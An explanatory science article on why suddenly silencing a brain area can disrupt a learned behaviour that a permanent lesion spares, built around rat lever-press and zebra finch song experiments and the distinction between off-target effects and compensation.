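# Why sudden silencing of a brain area can disrupt a learned behaviour that permanent damage spares

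## What do sudden silencing and permanent damage each show about a brain area?

Rats that have learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, perform the sequence badly while a drug silences part of their motor cortex, a region of the brain's outer sheet that helps to control movement. Yet rats with a destroyed motor cortex still perform it well when they return to the lever days later. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) described this mismatch and a similar one in the zebra finch, a small songbird that learns its courtship song. It seems odd that silencing does more harm, because destroying an area permanently removes everything that silencing it removes temporarily.

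Neuroscientists use both sudden silencing and permanent damage to test whether a behaviour depends on a brain area. Recordings and brain scans can show that the area's activity rises and falls with the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour would continue without the area. An acute inactivation silences the area suddenly and reversibly, for anything from milliseconds to hours. A lesion destroys the tissue, and its chronic effects are those seen days or more afterwards.

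### Lesions

The oldest evidence came from accidents and disease. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023), in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, recall three patients who appear in most textbooks: Phineas Gage, whose injury linked social restraint to the prefrontal cortex; Victor Leborgne, whose case tied speech production to the lower frontal lobe; and Henry Molaison (H.M.), whose memory loss pointed to the hippocampus. Such cases are hard to interpret because stroke damage follows the blood vessels rather than the borders between brain areas, and researchers usually first see the patient days, weeks or years after the injury.

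Experimenters who make lesions in animals can choose where and when to make them. Jean Pierre Flourens was making such lesions in the 1820s, and surgeons still use a method descended from his, aspiration, in which they open the skull and remove tissue by suction. Aspiration also cuts fibres of passage, the axons that run through the area on their way to somewhere else. Excitotoxic lesions spare these fibres. The experimenter injects a toxin such as ibotenic acid, which overstimulates the neurons until they die.

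The choice of lesion method can change the conclusion. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) gives the example of the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex was removed by aspiration had trouble when experimenters swapped which object earned a reward, so for years researchers thought the area was needed for this kind of relearning. Monkeys that lost the same area to a toxin had no such trouble. When researchers then aspirated only a small part of the area, chosen to cut the fibres passing through it, the deficit came back. The deficit therefore came from damage to those fibres rather than from the loss of the area's neurons.

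A lesion also damages tissue outside the area removed. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) removed the primary visual cortex of mice and later found far fewer neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to it. A deficit that persists after a lesion may therefore come partly from this secondary loss.

The limitation of lesion studies that matters most for the mismatch is the delay before testing. After aspiration or a toxin injection, an animal needs a few days to a few weeks to recover from the operation, so experimenters rarely see what it can do in the first hours and usually test a brain that has had time to adjust. Bray, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, built a device partly to shorten this delay. It passes a current of 150 microamperes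 for less than a minute between two electrodes already in a monkey's cortex, which kills a small volume of tissue and lets recording resume within minutes. They also argue that only a lasting loss can bring out the brain's long-term adaptation, and that if the behaviour comes back, the dead neurons were not themselves necessary for it, though they may have contributed to it when they were killed.

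### Drugs and light

Muscimol is the usual drug for silencing a brain area. It activates GABA-A receptors, the receptors for the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and neurons near the needle tip stop firing. According to Bell and Bultitude, drugs of this kind take 10 to 20 minutes to reach full effect and wear off after a few hours, though traces can linger for a day. Because no tissue dies, each animal can serve as its own control. Otchy and colleagues gave their rats muscimol on one experimental day and a salt solution on the next. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes this alternation as the general advantage of reversible methods in monkeys, whose habits and starting biases differ between animals and drift over time.

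Optogenetics is faster and more selective. Experimenters use a virus or breeding to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then shine light on them through a fibre or a window in the skull. Some of these proteins make a neuron fire and others prevent it from firing. To silence a patch of cortex, an experimenter can either suppress its excitatory neurons directly or excite the local inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. The effect starts within milliseconds, so an experimenter can silence an area on, for example, a third of trials, mixed in with untouched ones, and find out when during a task the area's activity matters, which isn't possible with a drug that lasts for hours.

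Sudden silencing seldom stops all activity, however. When Quintana and colleagues used light to silence mouse visual cortex, firing in response to a full-contrast image fell by about 83 per cent. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of experiments on hearing, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out that nobody quite knows how connected areas treat the remaining activity. They may treat it as ordinary input, even though it no longer carries reliable information about the sound.

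### From a broken behaviour to a claim about an area

Experimenters reason the same way from sudden silencing and permanent damage. If behaviour X fails when area A is silenced or destroyed, they conclude that A is involved in X. The experiment alone does not show that A stores or computes something X uses, though "involved" is easily read that way. It shows only that X depended on A's activity, or on something else that changed when A went quiet.

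A stricter version is the double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs behaviour X and spares behaviour Y, while damage to area B impairs Y and spares X. This protects well against explanations such as drowsiness or general ill health, which would impair both behaviours. It protects less well against mistaking an indirect effect for a direct one. If A supplies input to circuits that serve only X, disturbing those circuits through A will impair X and spare Y, just as if A produced X itself.

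By the same reasoning, if X survives the loss of A, then X does not need A. Many neuroscientists distrust this inference when it rests on lesions, because the brain may have found another way to do X while the animal was recovering. On this view, acute inactivation is the cleaner test because it gives the brain no time to find a substitute. Slonina and colleagues make the more moderate claim that temporary methods, especially those with a rapid onset, are less confounded by plasticity and so show more clearly what an area normally takes part in. For the same reason, Otchy and colleagues tested their rats for only ten minutes under muscimol, to keep them from learning a way around the deficit.

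Sudden, reversible silencing leaves the brain little time to adapt, but adaptation can still begin while the effects are being measured. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, researchers silenced an area of parietal cortex called LIP on one side of the brain, and the subjects began to choose the opposite side less often. This bias shrank over a few hundred trials within a session, and shrank further across sessions that were days apart.

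### Two explanations of a mismatch

In a simplified brain, area A sends input to circuit B, which drives behaviour X. One experimenter silences A for an hour, and X is severely disrupted. Another destroys A, waits a week, and finds X intact. Two quite different explanations fit these results.

According to the compensation explanation, A normally contributes to X. After the lesion, another part of the brain takes over A's role or the animal learns to perform X by a different method, so by the end of the week its behaviour no longer shows that A contributed. If this explanation is right, sudden silencing gives the more trustworthy evidence about A's role.

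In the off-target explanation, B could have driven X by itself all along. But B normally receives steady input from A, and when that input suddenly stops, B's activity drops or loses its pattern, and X fails. Over the following days B recovers, perhaps through homeostatic regulation, the slow process by which neurons adjust their own excitability to bring their activity back towards its usual level. X then returns without any other area having to learn anything. In this case the acute result is misleading because it makes A look more important than it is. Otchy and colleagues call an area with this kind of influence permissive, as opposed to an instructive area, which supplies information that the behaviour needs.

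In the off-target explanation, the lesion at first disturbs B just as the drug does. An experimenter who could test the animal an hour after the damage should see the same collapse in behaviour. The two kinds of experiment then differ mostly in when the animal is tested.

Eye movements show how hard the two explanations can be to tell apart. Two areas in the monkey brain, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, each connect directly to the brainstem circuit that produces saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Permanently losing either area impairs a monkey's saccades only briefly, but losing both impairs them permanently. That pattern suggests two independent routes, each sufficient alone. Electrically stimulating the frontal eye field normally triggers a saccade. But when experimenters first silenced the colliculus with lidocaine,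 a local anaesthetic, the stimulation triggered one only about half the time, and those saccades landed erratically.

Bell and Bultitude interpret this as compensation, in which the frontal route can take over from the colliculus, but only after the brain has had time to reorganise. An off-target effect could also explain it. The frontal route may have worked throughout, while the brainstem circuit, having suddenly lost one of its two inputs, responded poorly to the other. Here the colliculus is A, the brainstem circuit is B and the saccade is X. The behaviour alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

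An animal that recovers by relearning a task should need to practise it again, whereas a circuit that only has to regain its balance should recover without practice. Preventing practice can help distinguish these explanations, which is why Otchy and colleagues studied trained lever presses and learned song. An animal keeps using its basic movements and senses after a lesion, and so keeps practising them, but experimenters can keep a rat away from its lever.

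In a real brain, unlike a chain of three, A feeds many circuits, B receives input from many areas, and each of these may contribute to X. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) single out such systems, in which a large network shares a function, as the ones where causal experiments are hard to interpret.

### Off-target effects and spread

An off-target effect is a disturbance of a circuit that the experimenter did not manipulate, caused by a sudden change in its input. Spread, a more familiar problem, occurs when the drug diffuses or the light scatters into tissue outside the intended area and acts on it directly. Some authors call both off-target effects. Slonina and colleagues, for example, use the term when a drug or cooling device silences a neighbouring area.

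The spread of silencing to neighbouring areas has misled researchers. When they silence the primary auditory cortex to study hearing, they often unintentionally silence part of a neighbouring area called the dorsal zone. In one experiment that Slonina and colleagues describe, researchers silenced the two areas separately and then together. Only silencing both impaired the ability to locate sounds as much as others had attributed to the primary area.

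Experimenters can limit or check the drug's spread by using a smaller dose, injecting a dye to see how far a given volume travels, or putting the drug into neighbouring tissue to see whether the behaviour suffers. Otchy and colleagues used all of these checks across their two species. None of them would remove an off-target effect, because silencing every neuron in A and none outside it would still suddenly cut off B's input from A.

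### An older name for trouble at a distance

Neurologists knew of such remote effects long before anyone could switch an area off and on. Constantin von Monakow used the word diaschisis from 1902, according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*. In 1914 he gave it its settled meaning, a temporary loss of excitability in intact regions connected to an injured one. Carrera and Tononi (2014) recount in *Diaschisis* that brain scans from the late 1970s onwards found regions with depressed activity far from strokes, but that after damage to the cortex these regions rarely accounted for patients' deficits. Many neurologists lost interest, they write, until studies of connections between areas revived the subject.

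Giulio Tononi, who co-wrote that history, said one could already suspect that an acute manipulation had "effects at a distance", but nobody had shown it as explicitly as the rat and songbird experiments did. Williams quotes him in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, a news report from the week the results came out.

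## What happens to a rat's learned lever presses when motor cortex is silenced or destroyed?

A thirsty rat gets a drop of water if it presses a lever, waits 700 milliseconds and presses again. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard University built this task to find out which parts of the brain a rat needs to learn a movement and which it needs to perform it afterwards. The laboratory published its lesion results first, in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015). Later that year, Otchy and colleagues used a drug and light to alter motor cortex activity in rats performing the same task.

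### The task

Rats learn the task by trial and error. At first a rat earns water for a wide range of intervals, and automated equipment in its home cage narrows the range as the rat's timing improves. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the rats needed 10,000 to 15,000 trials to master the task.

The neuroscientist John Kubie explains in *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning* (2015) that rats are poor at judging such short times, so each one finds a movement that happens to last about 700 milliseconds and fits it between the presses. One scratched the cage wall, and another moved its paw like a DJ turning a record. With practice the movement becomes nearly identical from one trial to the next. Lecture slides by Ölveczky (2015), *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, show that the path of a rat's paw was more regular after six weeks of training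 than after ten days. Ölveczky assumes that the rats never worked out that the task was about timing and learned only that a particular routine brought water.

Most earlier work on learned movement used tasks that need dexterity, such as reaching for and grasping food, and motor cortex is essential for fine control of the paw and fingers. A rat that fails such a task after a motor cortex lesion may have lost the skill or may just have become clumsy. Pressing a lever with a whole limb needs little dexterity, so a failure is easier to attribute to loss of the learned sequence.

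Each rat has its own odd routine, so a rat that lost its routine and had to learn the task again would probably end up with a different movement. A rat that returns to the lever and makes exactly the same movement as before has therefore almost certainly kept its old routine.

### Lesions after training and before it

Kawai and colleagues trained rats until their performance was steady, then destroyed the primary motor cortex and the neighbouring secondary motor cortex. They lesioned the hemisphere opposite the working paw first, because each side of motor cortex mainly controls the opposite side of the body, and later lesioned the other hemisphere. The rats returned to the task 5 to 10 days after a lesion. On their first day back, they made the same movements as before, and Kawai and colleagues found no discernible effect of the lesions. According to Ölveczky's slides, one of the 11 rats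 showed a significant effect.

Kubie mentions "a few rats" whose routines broke down, rather than one, and says that these animals had included finger movements in their routines. The counts may differ because a rat can be visibly worse without the change being statistically significant. On either count, most rats kept their skill, and the exceptions fit the idea that motor cortex matters for dexterity. With only 11 rats, a small loss of precision could have gone unnoticed, but the loss under muscimol, which is what needs explaining, was large.

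The laboratory also lesioned 11 rats before they ever saw the lever and compared them with 15 intact rats over tens of thousands of trials. It tracked the average interval between presses, the variability of that interval (its standard deviation divided by its mean) and the share of animals that had learned the task. The lesioned rats started out like the intact ones and pressed the lever with similar movements. But their timing stayed variable through months of training, and they never developed a precise routine.

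Rats without motor cortex could not learn the task in months, so it is unlikely that trained rats relearned it after losing motor cortex. General ill health or a weak paw is also unlikely to explain the failure to learn, because the same kind of lesion left the skill intact in rats that had already learned it.

Rats that had learned the lever task before losing motor cortex could still learn to change the timing of their presses afterwards, according to the doctoral thesis behind much of this work, *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences* (Kawai, 2014). The lesions also spared a version of the task in which an external cue prompted the rat, but they impaired a task that required precise joystick movements. Rats needed motor cortex to learn the lever sequence in the first place.

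Ölveczky concluded that circuits beneath the cortex store and carry out the finished skill, and that motor cortex helps train them during learning. The striatum, a structure below the cortex, is probably one of those circuits, because Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, found that silencing the thalamic neurons that project to the striatum disrupted the learned skill, while silencing the motor cortex neurons that project there did not. Other movements do depend on cortex after learning. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) found that suddenly inhibiting the cortex of mice blocked or froze a trained reach for food.

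### Silencing the same area with muscimol

If rats no longer need motor cortex once they have learned the skill, silencing it for an hour or two should not disrupt the skill. Otchy and colleagues tested this in five rats that had reached their best performance.

The researchers targeted the caudal forelimb area, the part of primary motor cortex that controls the front leg, in the hemisphere opposite the paw that did most of the pressing. To avoid major surgery on the test day, they opened the skull beforehand and sealed the hole under a removable cap. The rats then had ten days to recover and at least another week of training. On an injection day, a rat under light anaesthesia received the drug in tiny steps ten seconds apart, through a fine pipette 1.5 millimetres below the surface. The procedure took 15 to 30 minutes, and the rat was behaving normally again a few minutes later. Its ten-minute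 test began an hour and a half after the injection.

The standard dose was 100 nanolitres of 25 millimolar muscimol. Otchy and colleagues chose it to affect no more tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed and to keep the rats trying to do the task. One rat produced too few successful trials at this dose to analyse, so they cut the concentration for that rat to 1 millimolar. It then worked readily at the lever but still performed worse than usual.

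A trial counted as a success if the interval between presses was within 20 per cent of the target, or 560 to 840 milliseconds for a 700-millisecond target. The researchers compared each rat's success rate on muscimol with its rate after a salt-solution injection, and with a baseline from sessions between the skull surgery and the first injection. Because the muscimol tests lasted only ten minutes, the researchers used only the first ten minutes of every other session.

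Muscimol sharply reduced the success rate, and the paw no longer followed its usual path. An analysis of variance comparing each rat with itself across conditions showed a clear overall difference (F = 35.7, P = 0.002). In follow-up comparisons, muscimol differed from salt solution (P = 0.0002), and a gap this large would occur in about two of every ten thousand experiments if the drug did nothing. Salt solution and baseline were indistinguishable (P = 0.99). The rats had the same anaesthetic, needle and wait on salt-solution days, so none of these can account for the failure.

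Two rats also received larger volumes of the drug, 200 nanolitres in one and 400 in the other. They made a few single presses and earned no water. The larger doses impaired performance more, as expected if the drug was responsible, but we can learn little about the skill from these sessions because the rats stopped attempting it.

The most direct comparison comes from one rat, which Kawai and colleagues called Kansas. Kansas was the rat given the 1 millimolar dose of muscimol, and this very small amount of drug in its motor cortex disrupted the skill. After the muscimol sessions, the researchers destroyed its motor cortex, waited ten days and put it back on the task. Its paw followed the same path in the first session after the lesion as in the last session before it. This comparison rules out differences between the rats in the drug and lesion groups as the explanation, though only for a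 single animal.

### Did the drug reach more tissue than the lesion?

Muscimol did more harm than the lesion, possibly because it spread to regions that the lesion left alone, including the structures under the cortex that seem to carry the skill. Otchy and colleagues therefore compared the volumes of tissue affected by the drug and the lesion.

| Manipulation | Hemispheres | Tissue directly affected | When the rats did the task |
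| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lesion | both | more than 23 mm³ | first 5 to 10 days later |
| Muscimol | one | estimated from earlier work that found 4 to 14 mm³ | 1.5 hours later |
| Light stimulation | light on one | about 8 mm³ contained the light-sensitive protein | during the stimulation |

The muscimol figures come from two earlier studies in which other researchers injected one microlitre, ten times the volume Otchy and colleagues used, at 2 and 9 millimolar. Otchy and colleagues treat these as larger doses than their own and so as an upper limit. The volumes were larger, but the amount of drug was not clearly larger, because Otchy and colleagues used a more concentrated solution. Multiplying volume by concentration gives 2.5 nanomoles for their standard dose, against 2 and 9 nanomoles in the earlier studies. The top of the earlier range, 14 cubic millimetres, is therefore the safer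 upper limit, and it is still well below 23. Kansas received 0.1 nanomoles, a twentieth of the smaller earlier dose.

They also injected one rat with the dye fluorescein, at the standard volume and concentration, and examined its brain an hour and a half later, the same delay they used before testing. The dye covered a much smaller area than the lesions. Fluorescein may not spread exactly as muscimol does, and this was only one brain, but the result agrees with the volume estimate. The injections were also aimed at the middle of the forelimb area, well inside the region that the lesions removed. Direct spread of muscimol is therefore unlikely to explain the deficit, especially in Kansas.

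### Stimulating motor cortex with light

Otchy and colleagues also disturbed motor cortex by adding activity instead of removing it. In five other rats, a virus made neurons in the forelimb area produce Chrimson, a protein that excites a neuron when red light falls on it. They fixed a small battery-powered red lamp above the hemisphere opposite the working paw and switched it on with an infrared signal from the top of the cage.

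The rat's first press triggered the light, which stayed on for either 50 milliseconds or one second. About 30 per cent of trials received light, and the other trials in the same sessions served as the baseline. Both pulses reduced the rate of successful trials (P = 0.00003 for one second, tested in all five rats, and P = 0.01 for 50 milliseconds, tested in three). The longer pulse reduced it more (P = 0.004).

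The short pulse lasted a fourteenth of the target interval and ended long before the second press was due, but it still spoiled the trial. Neither pulse made a resting rat visibly move, so the light probably did not just jerk the paw off course, although a limb may be easier to disturb during an action than at rest.

The light also changed the activity of neurons that it did not act on directly. In two rats, the virus had reached about 31 per cent of the neurons in the sampled areas. But in later recordings from motor cortex under anaesthesia, about 69 per cent of the detected neurons responded to light, some after a delay that suggested other neurons had excited them. The second figure is probably too high, because many of the responsive cells were silent, and so undetectable, until the light came on. Even so, the gap shows that a disturbance can pass quickly from the manipulated cells to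 their neighbours.

Towards the end of his slides, Ölveczky mentions the yips, in which an athlete suddenly loses a well-practised movement, and a poem about a centipede that falls over once someone asks which leg follows which. He seems to suggest that activity in motor cortex can interfere with a movement that other circuits produce well enough alone. The stimulation results are compatible with this, but they come from rats given an artificial pulse and are not evidence about athletes.

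### What the rat experiments leave open

Otchy and colleagues describe the rats' skill as recovering after a lesion, but nobody saw it fail or recover. The rats were away from the lever for at least five days after surgery and could do the task when they returned. The rat experiments therefore don't test the off-target explanation's prediction that the skill collapses in the first hours after a lesion.

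In their main comparison, Otchy and colleagues plot their muscimol results beside lesion results from Kawai's rats in the second week of training after the lesion. By then the rats had practised again, and Kawai's thesis found that lesioned rats could still adjust a sequence they already knew, so these results cannot by themselves rule out some improvement with practice. The case against relearning rests instead on the first-day results in Kawai and colleagues and on the Kansas results.

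A rat kept from the lever also still uses the same front legs to walk, groom and eat. Suppose motor cortex normally helps to steady the leg, and muscimol made the leg weak or clumsy. The rat would then fail the task on the drug even with its learned sequence intact. After a lesion, ordinary use could restore enough control of the leg for the sequence to reappear on the first day back at the task. The recovery would then depend partly on everyday use of the leg, even without practice of the task.

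We can't tell from the success rate whether a rat lost the timing, lost control of its paw or became distracted, because any of these would make it fail the trial. The paw tracking showed that the movement itself had changed, but not why. Two rats gave up on the larger doses, so the drug may also have weakened movement or motivation at the lower dose. Because the researchers picked a dose that kept the rats working, the size of the deficit partly reflects that choice and doesn't measure how much the skill depends on motor cortex.

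The stimulation experiment has a different limitation. Exciting a third of the neurons in a patch of cortex sends downstream circuits a burst of signals they would never normally receive at that moment, which might disrupt even a circuit that doesn't need motor cortex. The experiment is good evidence that motor cortex can reach the circuits behind the skill, but it has no matching lesion and can't show what happens when the input stops.

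The groups were small, with five rats for each method, and the researchers knew which treatment each animal had received. These limitations do little to weaken the main result, because automated equipment ran the training, the timing of two lever presses leaves little room for observer bias, and the difference between muscimol and salt solution was large.

A more basic gap is that nobody recorded from the circuits that were supposedly disturbed. Motor cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia (which include the striatum), thalamus, cerebellum, brainstem and spinal cord, and any of these might have been disrupted when the signals stopped. The rat results fit an off-target effect, but researchers had only inferred that effect from behaviour, and in 2015 they did not yet know which of these circuits produced the lever presses. They knew far more about the circuit for zebra finch song, so Otchy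 and colleagues could record from the downstream area in that circuit.

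## What happens to a zebra finch's song when an input to its song circuit is silenced or destroyed?

A male zebra finch learns one courtship song by imitating an adult and, once grown, sings it every day in nearly the same form. The core of the song is a motif, a fixed string of three to five syllables. A performance usually opens with a few introductory notes, followed by several repeats of the motif. Each bird has its own motif, so a bird that still sings its old motif after a lesion has kept what it learned, as with the rats' lever routines.

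A few small clusters of neurons, called nuclei, produce the song. HVC sends signals to a nucleus called RA, and RA drives the brainstem neurons that control breathing and the vocal organ. A side branch runs from HVC through the basal ganglia and another nucleus, LMAN, to RA.

Most researchers think HVC sets the timing of the song. *The Song Must Go On* (Poole, Markowitz and Gardner, 2012) describes two findings behind this view. Each HVC neuron that projects to RA fires one short burst per song, at the same moment in every rendition to within milliseconds. When experimenters cool HVC, which slows its cells, the whole song slows down while its sounds hardly change. Cooling RA has no such effect. An adult that loses HVC on both sides can produce only subsong, which is driven by the basal ganglia branch and resembles the babble of a very young bird.

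Nif is one of four regions that *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird* maps as sending signals to HVC. Its volume is about 0.035 cubic millimetres, less than a six-hundredth of the tissue that the rat lesions removed. Lewandowski, Vyssotski and colleagues (2013), in *At the interface of the auditory and vocal motor systems*, place Nif in a loop that links hearing with singing. It is the main route by which auditory signals reach HVC.

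While a bird sings, though, Nif does not seem to relay what the bird hears. In *A Neural Code That Is Isometric to Vocal Output*, researchers played noise or calls over the songs of four adults and four juveniles, and the Nif neurons they recorded fired just as they did without the interruption. These neurons fire before the sound. *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* reports that the Nif neurons that project to HVC burst at the start of syllables. Judging from recordings alone, Nif appears to help produce the song.

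Lesions had suggested otherwise. In 2005 Cardin, Raksin and Schmidt destroyed Nif in adult zebra finches and concluded that the song system needs it to process sound but not to sing. But finches usually don't sing for a day or two after surgery, so this kind of experiment misses the first hours after the damage.

### Measuring how far a song has changed

Otchy and colleagues split their sound recordings into syllables wherever the loudness crossed a threshold, then measured each syllable's duration and its Wiener entropy, which indicates how noisy a sound is. On their logarithmic scale, white noise scores zero and a pure tone scores minus infinity, so a clear whistle scores much lower than a rasp. Adult finches control both features tightly, so on a chart of duration against entropy, an adult's syllables form a few compact clusters, one for each type of syllable, while a babbling bird's syllables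 are spread across the chart.

To compare two such charts, the researchers calculated the Wasserstein distance between them. If each chart is a layer of sand, deepest where the bird's syllables are most common, this distance is the least work needed to move the first chart's sand into the second chart's arrangement. It equals the smallest possible value of Σ f(i,j) × d(i,j), where f(i,j) is the share of the sand that goes from cell i to cell j, and d(i,j) is the straight-line distance between those cells.

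Here, each cell was 1.25 milliseconds wide and 0.025 units of log entropy high. If half of a bird's syllables became 10 milliseconds longer and nothing else changed, half of the sand would move 8 cells and the distance would be 4. A bird's song varies from day to day, so the researchers used the distance between two consecutive days before any manipulation as their baseline.

This distance ignores the order of the syllables, so a bird that sang its motif's syllables in reverse order would score the same as one that sang them correctly. Otchy and colleagues therefore also measured how often a bird completed its motif, by dividing the number of complete motifs by the number of times the bird sang the motif's first syllable. They also timed 100 consecutive motifs at the same hour each day to see whether the song had sped up or slowed down.

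### Destroying Nif on both sides

The researchers first repeated the lesion experiment. To find Nif, they gave HVC small electrical pulses, which travel backwards along the axons connecting the two nuclei, and looked for the place where neurons responded. They then injected NMA, an excitotoxin. A single 27-nanolitre injection did not reliably destroy all of Nif, so they switched to two 18-nanolitre injections, 0.2 millimetres apart. Their results come from five birds whose brain slices showed that Nif was completely gone in both hemispheres.

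The birds began to sing again two days after the operation, and their songs closely resembled the old ones. They hadn't sung in between, so they couldn't have relearned the song by practising it. Over days 2, 3 and 7, the Wasserstein distance from the original song did not differ reliably from the baseline (F = 2.21, P = 0.14). A test on five birds can easily miss a small change, and the tempo did change slightly.

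### Silencing Nif with muscimol

To see the effect of sudden silencing, the researchers needed adult finches that would sing soon after an injection, while awake and with their heads held still. They placed each of five birds in a foam restraint for about ten minutes every morning for 10 to 14 days, until it reliably sang within half an hour. On test days they injected 27 nanolitres of 50-millimolar muscimol into Nif on each side. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes.

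After muscimol injections, the finches' normal songs gave way to syllables that varied wildly, had little structure and sounded like subsong. The Wasserstein distance was far larger after muscimol than after salt solution (P = 0.00001). Six to eight hours after the injection, when the drug had largely worn off, the songs were again indistinguishable from those of the salt-solution sessions.

The researchers then compared the lengths of these syllables with those recorded in another laboratory from five finches that had lost HVC on both sides, and found no significant difference (P = 0.24). In this respect, birds with a silenced Nif and an intact HVC sang much like birds with no HVC. This similarity is a clue to where the problem arose. If Nif supplied only one part of the song, such as the start of each syllable, we might expect its loss to damage only that part.

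*A sensorimotor area in the songbird brain is required for production* (2016) strengthens this reading with evidence from younger birds. Silencing Nif in late juveniles, which already sang a stereotyped song, made them go back to something like subsong, the babbling of young birds. Silencing LMAN as well stopped them singing altogether. LMAN is the outlet of the basal ganglia branch that drives subsong, so the babbling had come from that branch, and HVC was apparently contributing too little to produce any song by itself. Permanent lesions of Nif disturbed song in this study too, but it recovered within a day.

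Spread of the drug is a more serious worry here than in the rats because the target is so small. Nif's volume is 0.035 cubic millimetres, or 35 nanolitres. The 27-nanolitre injection was about three quarters of that, so some muscimol must have leaked out. If it had reached HVC, that would easily explain the babbling without any role for Nif.

Otchy and colleagues ran two checks on whether the muscimol disrupted song by spreading from Nif to HVC. In five birds they injected the full dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC. A drug that acted by diffusing to HVC should have had a stronger effect from there, but the song did not change. In two birds that tended to sing within ten minutes of an injection, they put only 9 nanolitres into Nif. The smaller dose should have acted later or more weakly if it had to reach HVC, but the song broke down about as badly as with the full dose,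 and in one recording it had done so by three minutes after the injection. Dye injected with the muscimol also showed that every injection aimed at Nif had landed inside it. The researchers did not test sites below or beside Nif, so the checks rule out direct silencing of HVC more firmly than direct silencing of other neighbouring areas.

### Recording from HVC as Nif dies

By this point the songbird results matched the rat results. The researchers next needed to observe HVC during the two days that surgery normally makes unobservable, so they operated in advance. In 11 birds they implanted a stimulating electrode at Nif and a recording probe in HVC in the same hemisphere, then let the birds recover until they sang normally. Later, while a bird was singing in its cage, they passed 50 microamperes through the electrode for 30 to 40 seconds. The current destroyed the tissue around the tip and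 stopped the song at once, without anaesthetic or another operation. The birds sang again after 1.3 hours on average.

The lesions varied in accuracy, and when the researchers examined the brains afterwards, they found that the lesions had destroyed anywhere from none to all of Nif. The main results come from the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of it.

HVC normally fires steadily between songs. This background activity fell sharply as soon as Nif was gone, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, HVC had regained about a third of the lost activity by the time the average bird sang again, and nearly all of it by the next day.

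Some of the first vocalisations after the lesion bore no resemblance to the bird's song. Others were recognisable, and for these the researchers could compare HVC's activity during the motif with its activity before the lesion. Because a bird's singing speed varies, they stretched or compressed each recording to align the motif with a template, and adjusted the HVC signal to match, allowing for the 35 milliseconds by which HVC activity leads the sound. The correlation between the signal's shape and its shape before the lesion dropped immediately after the lesion (P = 0.003), as did the signal's overall strength (P = 0.002).

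In the hours after the lesion, HVC's activity was similar from one motif to the next but followed a very different course from before. The researchers had to exclude all vocalisations whose syllables they couldn't identify, so these measurements probably understate the early disruption.

| Measure | When it no longer differed reliably from normal |
| --- | --- |
| Completion of motifs, one-sided lesion | the day after the lesion |
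| Duration and entropy of syllables, one-sided lesion | day 2 |
| Shape of HVC activity during song, one-sided lesion | start of day 3 |
| Strength of HVC activity during song, one-sided lesion | day 3 |
| Tempo of the motif, one-sided lesion | after day 4 |
| Tempo of the motif, two-sided lesion | still slow on day 7, the last day measured |

For the HVC measures, "normal" means the slight drift that occurs over several days in the same kind of recording from an intact bird. The researchers estimated this drift from three of the four birds before their lesions. The dates are approximate because, with four birds, a difference can lose statistical significance before it disappears.

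Even so, the measures in the table appear to have recovered at different times, so the table is not evidence of a single process that restores everything together. Background firing had probably returned by the next morning, when the song was still measurably abnormal and the shape of HVC's activity during song was more abnormal still. Regaining the usual amount of activity was apparently not enough to restore the song. The song's syllables also sounded normal about a day before HVC's activity looked normal. The song may tolerate some deviation in HVC, or the undamaged hemisphere may have helped to maintain it. The difference could also reflect the recording method, which picks up the combined spikes of many unidentified neurons and may register changes that don't affect the output to RA.

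The shape and strength of the activity recovered at different times of day. Over the first 60 hours, the shape moved back towards its old form mostly overnight (P = 0.01), while the strength increased during the day (P = 0.007) and not at night (P = 0.48). Otchy and colleagues suggest that sleep helps to restore old patterns of activity as well as to store new ones. The difference between day and night is less clear for shape than for strength, because the daytime change in shape only just missed significance (P = 0.053). The data also cover only two nights in each of four birds.

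### Was it the loss of Nif, or the current?

Passing a current through a singing bird's brain could disturb HVC whether or not it destroys Nif. The seven birds with smaller lesions can be used to check this. All 11 birds received the same current for about the same time, so how much of Nif a bird lost depended largely on where its electrode tip was. If the current itself had disturbed HVC, the birds whose lesions missed Nif should also have shown the disruption.

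The more of Nif a bird lost, the less its HVC activity resembled the earlier pattern (R = −0.91) and the weaker that activity became (R = −0.87). Lesion size accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation between birds in how much the pattern changed. With 11 birds, a correlation as strong as −0.91 would very rarely arise by chance (P = 0.0001).

The correlation could reflect the loss of Nif's neurons, damage to other axons that run through or beside the nucleus, or both, because an electrical lesion destroys both. The toxin experiment only partly resolves this. The toxin spared passing axons and the song was still intact on day 2, but the birds did not sing on the first day, and the researchers did not record from HVC in those birds.

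### The tempo that stayed slow

Otchy and colleagues describe the song as recovering fully after a lesion, which is fair for the identity of the syllables but not for tempo. After two-sided lesions, the motif was slower than before the lesions on every day they tested, through day 7 (P < 0.05). After one-sided lesions, it was slow for four days.

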